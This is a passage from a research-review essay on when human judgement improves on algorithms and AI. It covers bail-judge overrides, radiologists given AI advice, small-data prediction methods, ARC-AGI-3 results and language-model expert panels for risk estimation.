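where both rates are shares of the people released. The release rates have to match because judges, like doctors, differ in how much risk they accept. A judge who ranks defendants just as the algorithm does has a ΔM of zero, however many of its recommendations she overrides. It is above zero only if she ranks defendants less accurately than the algorithm does.

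The third step is the weakest because the true relationship might not be a straight line. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and making best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, and the main result hardly changed.

### What the judges' overrides achieved

The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

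On average, the overrides made predictions worse. Angelova and colleagues estimate that misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, which is about 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That 70% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from about 42% to 97%, but the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer.

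The judges appear to have done worse than chance. Of the people they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the judges tended to detain the safer defendants, only about 9% of whom would have committed misconduct if released. The 9% could be well off, though, because the 14.7% has a large margin of error. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released. But the number of incidents would have risen from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit them.

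Other goals, such as preventing violence, don't seem to explain the gap between the judges and the algorithm. The law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent offences. Fairness doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since the judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike. The algorithm was fairly basic, and 95% of the judges did worse than a machine-learning model that used the same facts.

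A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half (the correlation was 0.64), so the better judges were not just lucky. But they are hard to identify. They did not clearly differ from other judges in years of experience, having a law degree, political party or number of overrides, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise for the court to pick out the best 10% and let only them overrule the algorithm.

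### Which extra facts helped and which misled

To see what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained those who very probably did worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contained everyone else, so it included more than the best 10%. Overrides by the weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points, while overrides by the stronger group lowered it by 1.5 points.

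The two groups used the recorded facts in almost the same way. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians' ratings. The two models performed about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The stronger judges therefore seem to have done better because of how they used facts the algorithm didn't have.

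Little of this private information came from meeting the defendant. Judges generally decided from a written report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained several things the algorithm ignored. Compared with the stronger judges, the weaker ones were less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, and people about whom court staff had noted a specific concern, such as a threat to a victim, even though these facts did predict misconduct.

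Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and the weaker judges on race. The stronger judges also more often released people on condition that they accept supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. The weaker judges more often demanded cash bail, which meant guessing what a defendant could afford. Treatment and supervision may prevent misconduct, so some of the stronger judges' advantage might come from helping people rather than predicting better.

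Dramatic events also misled the weaker judges. Occasionally a judge handled the case of someone who had been arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime while already awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white ones. There was no sign that the judges had picked out riskier people for the extra detentions.

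Earlier studies had mostly found the same thing. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could do substantially better than bail judges who worked without one. Their "predicted judge", a model of the judges' own decisions, also did better than the real judges. Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires. A 2021 study of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, found that most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. One exception is that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

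### Counting the same evidence twice

An algorithm's advice can also change what a person believes before she decides whether to override it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, review experiments in which people gave such advice too much weight and others in which they gave it too little. Giving it too much weight, called automation bias, can lead people to miss errors they had the information to catch. In one experiment, people supervising an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. In others, people lost faith in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was still better than the human alternative.

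A less obvious mistake is to count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each raise the alarm for 70% of people who have the disease and 1% of people who don't. An alarm from one of them puts the chance of disease at 6.5%. Alarms from both put it at 83%, but only if they make their mistakes independently. If both have looked at the same X-ray, the AI may misread the same harmless shadow that the doctor mistakes for disease. If they always agree, the chance is still 6.5% after the second alarm.

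The framework also gives a formula for what this mistake costs when someone is estimating a quantity. Let P be the amount of information in the doctor's starting estimate, before she knows anything about the patient, H the amount in the facts she then gathers, and A the amount in the AI's facts. If λ is the share of the AI's facts that she already has, and she treats its advice as entirely separate evidence, her average squared error is

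1 / T + 2λA / T², where T = P + H + A

The first term is what her error would be if there really were no overlap, and the second is the extra error that overlap causes. Suppose the doctor and the AI each have ten equally useful facts, and her starting estimate is worth another ten, so that P, H and A are all 1. On this scale, her error is 1 before she has any facts about the patient.

| Facts they share | Doctor alone | Doctor who ignores the overlap | Doctor who allows for the overlap |
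|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The AI alone would also have an error of 0.50. In the last row, the AI's advice makes her slightly less accurate, even though the AI is as accurate as she is and has two facts she lacks.

Now suppose the AI has 16 facts, and the doctor knows 8 of them plus two the AI doesn't have. The AI's error when working alone is 0.385. If the doctor uses its help but ignores the overlap, her error is 0.401, so it would be better to leave her out. If she allowed for the overlap, her error would be 0.375, lower than the AI's. In this model, an AI that keeps improving eventually outperforms any doctor who counts the shared facts twice, but it never outperforms one who combines the evidence perfectly. Real evidence doesn't come in equal units, so the exact figures don't matter much.

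### Radiologists with an AI's advice

Double counting seems to have done harm in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked them to assess chest X-rays, which they saw alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI didn't have the history, which included vital signs, lab results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray. Most of the conditions the radiologists were looking for have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

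The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their answers towards its predictions. Confident predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy, while uncertain ones reduced it. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own answers, but made confident radiologists less accurate.

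Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained this: the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading of the same image. In the researchers' model, good advice can leave radiologists worse off than no advice only if they make the second mistake, which counts the same evidence twice. The first mistake alone just wastes some of the advice's value. The researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Many more cases would belong in that last group if radiologists combined the two sources correctly, so training might change how cases should be divided.

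### When people reject good advice

Most people detect lies about as well as chance, so they have reason to accept help. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues gave 373 people short written statements about events such as a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI system on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants answered on the same scale. The researchers made the AI's verdicts right either 54% or 89% of the time, and told participants the accuracy rate.

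When the AI called a statement a lie, people's answers were on average 19 points (out of 100) closer to the truthful end than its verdict, but when it called a statement true, they were only 5 points closer to the lying end. The more confident the AI was that a statement was a lie, the further people moved from its verdict. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest, dislike accusing anyone of lying, and overrate their own ability to spot lies.

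The finding about confidence is less striking than it sounds, because someone who ignored the AI and always answered near the middle of the scale would also be furthest from its most confident verdicts. If people tend to believe what they read, that would also explain much of the difference between accusations and other verdicts.

The accuracy results don't have this problem. Given one lie and one true statement, the better AI could tell which was which 90% of the time, and people with its help could do so 76% of the time. With the poor AI, the figures were 54% for the AI alone and 57% for people with its help, a difference that could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a lie-detection algorithm was right 69% of the time. When people could adjust or overrule its answers, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

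### When advice hardly changes the decision

Professionals at work may react differently from volunteers in an online experiment. Lee and colleagues tested this on 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two about equally accurate models to predict an applicant's chance of admission, trained on slightly different past data. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw only one of the scores, chosen at random.

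Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when the higher score was shown instead of the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but an effect of that size would still matter to applicants. The university admitted only about 4% of those whose scores differed, so one percentage point would raise their chances by about a quarter. About 72% of the score differences were only one or two points on the ten-point scale, and larger differences produced no consistent pattern.

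So the officers don't seem to have followed the score mechanically. The experiment can't show whether they barely looked at it or used it but ignored small differences. It also can't show whether they decided well, since there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, and officers might have reacted more to an outright recommendation.

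Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions. For example, Lee and colleagues describe a study in Virginia where judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores. But the judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

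Overrides can have a small average effect and still matter a great deal to particular groups. In Kentucky, judges who departed from the recommended bail terms imposed harsher ones more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, workers' overrides instead reduced a racial disparity, cutting the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated from 20% to 9%.

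### People, AI systems and the two together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of such experiments. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. In over 95% of the combinations, the person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision.

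People with an AI's help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, a fairly large gain. But people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would therefore usually have done better to use only the better of the two.

The result depended heavily on who was better to start with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed the people, adding them cost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

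| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell real reviews from fake ones would have had little idea which of the AI's answers to reject. If that's right, overruling the AI does the most harm when it is done by the people its advice could help most.

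Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people had to choose between fixed options, as a judge or doctor often does, but may have helped when people had to create something, such as a text or an image. Telling people how confident the AI was or explaining its answer made no clear difference. Only three of the experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their results were slightly positive, but three experiments are far too few to be reliable.

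AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, so there are probably more tasks now where the AI does better alone and giving a person the final say would tend to lower accuracy. But the meta-analysis did not test whether combinations of people and AI did better when the people had facts the AI lacked, so it is better evidence about overrides in general than about overrides by people with such facts.

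A more hopeful explanation for the losses is that most participants had no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments didn't tell people whether their answers had been right. Those that did had somewhat better results. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't, perhaps because feedback lets people check whether a convincing explanation tends to come with a correct answer. The studies may have differed in other ways, so these comparisons are only a reason to test the idea directly.

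Bail judges get little feedback of this kind. When a released defendant commits a serious crime, the new case usually goes to a different judge. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about defendants who committed misconduct after release. A judge might learn from this whom she should have detained, but not which of the people she detained would have behaved well.

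## When there are few past cases to learn from

Courts decide on bail so often that researchers could check judges' overrides against tens of thousands of cases, but many other decisions leave no such record. The man with chest pain, for example, might have a rare heart condition that only three of the patients used to build the risk score had. The usual argument for human judgement in cases like his is that a person can learn from a handful of examples, while an algorithm needs thousands.

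This is partly right, since some algorithms do very badly with few cases. But others do well, and the hospital can choose which kind to use.

### Why flexible formulas need many cases

Statisticians split the average error of a prediction method into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If the method were built many times, each time from a different sample of past cases, its bias would be the gap between its average prediction and the right answer. Its variance would be how much its predictions changed from one sample to the next. Noise comes from facts nobody has, so no method can remove it.

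A flexible method can fit many patterns, which keeps its bias low. But in a small sample it can't distinguish real patterns from coincidences. If two of the three patients with the rare condition died, and both happened to be left-handed, a flexible enough method will predict a higher risk of death for left-handed patients.

Ordinary regression, which chooses the weights that best fit past cases, shows how fast this problem fades. Suppose the outcome really is a weighted sum of k facts plus noise with variance σ², the facts follow bell curves, and the equation has no constant term. After fitting the weights to n past cases, the expected squared error on a new case is

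σ² × [1 + k / (n − k − 1)]

The 1 is the noise and the fraction is the variance. There is no bias, because the equation has the right form. Now compare it with a rule whose weights someone fixed in advance, without looking at any past cases. That rule has no variance, but its weights are somewhat wrong, and we can suppose that this adds a squared bias of 0.3σ². With ten facts, the errors (in units of σ²) are:

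| Past cases | Fitted regression | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.00 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 2.11 | 1.30 |
| 44 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 1.30 |

The fixed rule does better with up to about 44 past cases and worse with more. This break-even point depends heavily on the number of facts. With the same bias, it would be 14 cases for three facts and 131 for 30. So whether the cases are few depends on how much must be learned from them.

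### Rules that hardly use the data

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for fixed weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). His simplest rule is to put every fact on the same scale, score each one so that a higher number means the outcome is more likely, and add up the scores with equal weights. A person still has to choose the facts and know whether each one is a sign for or against the outcome.

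One of his examples was predicting how teachers would later rate 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, using a test score, their earlier grades and the quality of their previous college. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated .19 with the later ones. Regression reached .38 on students it had not been fitted to, and equal weights reached .48. Goldberg's study had much more data, with 861 psychiatric patients, and there regression reached .46 and equal weights only .34. The two problems differed in other ways too, but this is the pattern we would expect from the arithmetic. Equal weights did better than the people in both cases; the people's average correlation on Goldberg's patients was .28.

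Other simple rules ignore most of the facts. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue that such rules, which they call heuristics, can be more accurate than complicated methods because their much lower variance can outweigh their bias. Their best-known example is "take-the-best", which picks the larger of two things, such as two German cities. It checks clues from the most reliable to the least, such as whether a city is the capital or has a top-division football team, and uses only the first one that separates the two. In a set of 20 such problems, regression fitted 77% of the original cases and take-the-best 75%, but on new cases take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

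When there is little information, it is better to give weak evidence a little weight than to ignore it. *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) shows that regression turns into equal weights or take-the-best when it starts with extremely strong assumptions about the weights and lets the data change almost nothing. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no starting assumptions. In all the paper's simulations, assumptions of intermediate strength did best.

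In a well-known case, a simple rule estimated flu levels more accurately than a large system. From 2008, Google Flu Trends estimated current flu levels in the United States from Google searches, using terms selected from about 50 million candidates. It missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and in early 2013 its estimates were about double the official figures. *Transparent Modeling of Influenza Incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a rule that uses a single number, the flu level in the latest official report, as its estimate of the current level. Over eight years, the rule's average error was about half of Google's.

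Google had plenty of searches but few flu seasons to learn from, and people's search habits kept changing. It also left out the latest official figure, the most useful number available. Lazer and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that combining Google's estimates with recent official figures gave better results than either alone. So this episode shows the value of recent data at least as much as the value of simplicity.

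### Whether people get the benefit

In these comparisons, a computer applied every one of the rules. The 71% for take-the-best is the score of a program that applied the rule perfectly every time. The results therefore don't measure human intuition, although they are often used to defend it.

Suppose a doctor uses the fixed rule from the table in her own judgements, with the same bias. Her answers also vary at random from day to day, as Goldberg's clinicians' did, which adds 0.2 to her error and brings the total to 1.5. She does better than the fitted regression when it has fewer than 31 cases to learn from, so in a study that compared only those two, human judgement would look better when data is sparse. But the fixed rule has a total error of 1.3, which is lower than hers regardless of the number of cases. To do better than the rule, she would need to know enough to bring her squared bias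 below 0.1.

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of notes on this research, describes how hard it is to reconcile evidence that experts are less accurate than very simple formulas with evidence that people seem to be very good judges of familiar problems in natural conditions. One possible explanation in the notes is that clinicians' judgement is itself a quick heuristic, about as accurate as a brain can be with limited time and information. If so, doctors have good reason to rely on it when they have no time to calculate, but not when their hospital can put the formula on a screen.

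A car-parts retailer ran a field experiment in which its merchants could override a data-driven tool. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but that they raised it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still climbing. The losses came from mature and declining products.

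One explanation is sparse data. A growing product usually has a short sales history, so the tool's forecasts for it would be poor and easier for the merchants to beat. Another explanation is private information. A merchant might know that a popular car is about to come out of warranty, and that its owners will soon take it to independent garages that buy parts from her.

Merchants may also just like to stock more than the tool recommends. Suppose the tool forecasts sales of 100 for each of two parts, and the growing one then sells 120 while the declining one sells 80. The tool is off by 20 on each. A merchant who adds 15 to every forecast is off by 5 on the growing part and 35 on the declining one, so she looks like an expert on new products even though she knows nothing about either part.

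The split by product stage fits all of these explanations, but they call for different remedies. If the tool only lags behind rising sales, the retailer should add a trend to it. If the merchants know about warranties, the retailer should record when those warranties end. To find out which explanations hold, the retailer could run Alur and colleagues' swapping test on pairs of products with equally long and similar sales records. In the meantime, it could allow overrides only for growing products, which would keep the gains and avoid most of the losses, whatever their cause. New ventures have no sales history, which makes forecasting harder for both people and algorithms.

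### Models that start with some knowledge

Equal weights are a crude way of bringing in knowledge from outside the sample. Newer models do this more flexibly. The best known for small tables is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022 and greatly improved in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025). It works like this:

1. A computer invents many millions of small tables, each with its own random set of causes and effects linking the facts to an outcome.
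2. It hides some of the outcomes in each table and trains a neural network to predict them from the rest.
3. A user gives the trained network a real table of past cases, together with the new cases. The network predicts the missing outcomes straight away, with no further training.

The network learns from the invented tables how facts and outcomes tend to be related, so an accidental pattern in a few dozen rows influences it less. The data has more influence as the number of rows grows. This is the middle ground that did best in Parpart, Jones and Love's simulations. In tests on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN outperformed in 2.8 seconds a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. A successor released in November 2025 handles up to 50,000 rows.

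TabPFN uses no medical knowledge, so swapping the names of the blood pressure and shoe size columns would not change its predictions. Large language models can use such knowledge because their training text includes writing about blood pressure. In *TabLLM* (2023), Stefan Hegselmann and colleagues turned table rows into sentences and used a language model to predict the outcome. It was competitive with strong standard methods when given very few examples, and usually did better than chance even with no examples. Some results of this kind are inflated because popular test tables are on the internet and models may have memorised them, as Bordt and colleagues showed in *Elephants Never Forget* (2024).

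A doctor who meets a rare heart condition relies mainly on general knowledge, such as how the heart works and what similar conditions do. That knowledge gave doctors an advantage over a regression fitted to three patients, but it gives them a much smaller advantage over a model trained on the same textbooks.

### Learning an unfamiliar environment

People may still be better than algorithms at learning something entirely new, when neither textbooks nor past cases help. Researchers have tested this with small computer games whose rules the player has to discover.

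*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called WorldTest. A player first explores a grid of coloured cells for as long as they like, with no goal or score. The player then gets one of three tasks: work out what is in a hidden part of the grid, spot when a rule changes, or bring the grid into a given state. The researchers gave 129 tasks to 517 people and to five AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on all three kinds of task.

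People also explored differently from the models. About an eighth of people's actions were resets, which return the grid to its starting state, and another eighth were deliberate pauses to see what would happen. For every model, resets and pauses together made up less than 7% of actions. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to test a guess about the rules. The models often detected contradictions to the rules they had inferred, but kept applying those rules.

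The size of the gap is less certain because the human score was the 80th-percentile result among the 20 people who tried each task, while each model had only one attempt. Warrier and colleagues used that percentile instead of the average because many online participants make little effort. If five people solved a right-or-wrong task and 15 failed, the human score was 100%.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*, is a harder test of the same ability. It consists of 135 games, most of them secret, and each has several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to work out even what counts as winning. The score for each level is roughly

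(human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure is the median among people who completed the level. An AI that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Levels it doesn't complete count as zero, and later levels count for more.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, put the best official score in July at 7.78%. Then scores rose very quickly, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, report:

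| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two changes to the standard setup affected GPT-5.6's scores. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The changed setup preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. This setup seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

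In a forum post, momom2 objects that ARC-AGI-3's scoring almost guarantees people a high mark. This is a good criticism of the original comparison, which gave humans "100%" and AI less than 1%. A game qualified if at least two of about ten people finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the secret ones, and only 145 of those attempts (42%) reached the end. People who gave up did not lower the human benchmark, but an AI that finished every level in three times as many actions as the benchmark would have scored 11%.

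But the later results are more impressive because the benchmark favours people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. A few months earlier, Zeng and colleagues had needed special software to get models to write down a game's rules as a program, test them and revise them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that also works this way. It runs on a single graphics card without internet access and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

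Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used those puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. The secret games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, so practice helps less, though it still helps. Many people have had practice too, from years of playing video games.

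The games are also easier to learn from than most decisions with sparse data. A player can try something, see the result at once and try again, and the rules stay the same throughout. The doctor has three old files on the rare heart condition and can't experiment on the man to learn more. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore undermine the general claim that only people can learn quickly in new situations, but they don't show that a model would learn more from those three files than she would.

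## Estimating risks and events that have no track record

The doctor judging a rare heart condition had three old files, but some questions have no past cases at all. Nobody has records of how often criminals with next year's AI tools will break into hospitals, or of how fast the ice sheets melt in a climate that doesn't exist yet. An algorithm has nothing to learn from, so people often leave such questions to experts, who haven't seen any past cases either. Nobody has the facts that will decide the outcome.

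### How a Delphi panel works

The usual way to get a number for something nobody can measure is structured expert elicitation, which means questioning experts by a fixed procedure. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s:

1. A facilitator writes down exactly what the experts should estimate and under what assumptions, and sends them all the same evidence.
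2. Each expert works alone and sends back an estimate with written reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower ones, without names.
4. The experts revise their estimates. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle down.
5. The facilitator combines the final estimates, for example by taking their average or median.

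Working alone at first stops the experts from following whoever speaks first, and leaving out names makes it harder for a famous expert to win with a weak argument. But the method is slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, took several hundred experts and several years.

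Checking whether the answers were right is also very hard. Suppose one panel says that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital has a 10% chance of success, another says 30%, and an attack then succeeds. Success is three times as likely if the second panel is right, but it could easily happen under either estimate. To find out which estimate is better, we would need dozens of attacks by equally skilled criminals on equally well-defended hospitals, but both the criminals and the defences keep changing. Many estimates also depend on a condition, such as a certain amount of warming, that may never be met.

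Engineers can partly avoid this problem by breaking a rare accident into the more common failures that would together cause it. If a pump fails once in 100 uses and its backup once in 50, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 5,000 uses. Engineers can calculate this even if both have never failed together. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that this approach assumes people can list in advance the ways a system might fail. They think that is a poor assumption for AI systems, which people use for many purposes and in many settings.

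### A panel of language models

Lorenz and Fritz used language models for every role in a Delphi study, including the facilitator. Each panel consisted of five copies of one model, each instructed to answer as a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

Lorenz and Fritz couldn't check estimates of unobservable risks, so they tested the panels on questions with known answers. Other teams had published the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. The two researchers hid one success rate at a time, showed a panel the rest, and asked it to estimate the missing one.

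Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 gave estimates that had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other rates. When the researchers withheld the names of the agents and the task sets, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one set and to −0.22 and −0.40 on the others. The correlation can be negative because a panel without names can do little more than guess the average of the rates it can see, and that average is lower when the hidden rate is higher.

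This shows that the panels used the evidence they had. But nearly all the improvement came from the agents' names, and task descriptions barely helped. The high correlations therefore seem to reflect mainly the models' knowledge of which AI systems were better than others. The models also had the results of nine to 22 other agents for comparison, which would not be available for a risk without a track record. On one task set, the panels made their largest errors when the hidden agent was better than all the agents they could see, the closest this test came to an unprecedented case.

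The headline correlations also make the panels' estimates look better than they were. On one task set, the correlation was about 0.96 overall but averaged 0.71 within each type of task, because some types were much harder than others and the panels' estimates reflected that. The accuracy test used only one round of answers, so it could not show whether discussion between the models helped.

The panels were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The models' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the task set, which makes them too unreliable to treat as safe limits.

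Agreement within a panel wasn't a good sign of certainty either. In one set of estimates, five personas using the same model initially differed by 2.4 points on average, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the facilitator's summary, the personas differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz suggest judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and the differences between models, which seems sensible.

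### When the models agree with the experts

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with three groups of human experts. One group came from a study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out a ransomware attack. The experts discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and then estimated again. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

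Murray and colleagues had also tried simulated experts, which gave similar probabilities to the human experts but lower quantities, lower total risk and narrower ranges. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in the number of attackers and attacks than the human experts did, while GPT-5.1's estimates stayed closer to the starting figures. Whether simulated experts estimated more or less risk than the humans therefore depended on the model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

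In another comparison, human experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one panel by 5 percentage points on average. But that panel differed from a second panel by 16.6 points, so at least one panel must have been off by 8 points or more. GPT-5.1 did well only if the first panel was the more accurate one.

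The third comparison was with a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. For 2050, with strong warming, the experts' median was about 120 millimetres and both models' medians were about 65. Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 measurements from after 2018, and its estimates fell by 11% to 28%. In the strong-warming scenario, the lower estimates were further from the experts'. If the new measurements are a good guide, moving away from the experts made the estimates more accurate.

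A language model's estimate can agree with experts' estimates and still be wrong, because models learn from what experts write and can pick up their mistakes along with their knowledge. If both estimates are 30%, the model's may only repeat the experts' opinion. Both can then be wrong in the same way, as when a doctor and an AI system misread the same shadow on an X-ray.

Comparing the models' answers with those of human experts can still reveal mistakes. According to the evidence in the ransomware exercise, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000. When asked about the size of the payment, most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz noticed the problem because they had human answers to compare. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human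 median. A hospital that used the models to avoid paying for a human panel might not notice such a problem.

### Forecasts that people can check

Forecasting contests avoid this difficulty by asking whether events will happen within the next few months. The deciding facts aren't available when the forecasts are due, but anyone can see the result afterwards.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest between professional forecasters and bots, which are programs that gather news and use language models to make forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using the other questions, to avoid choosing bots that had merely been lucky against the professionals. It then combined each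 team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

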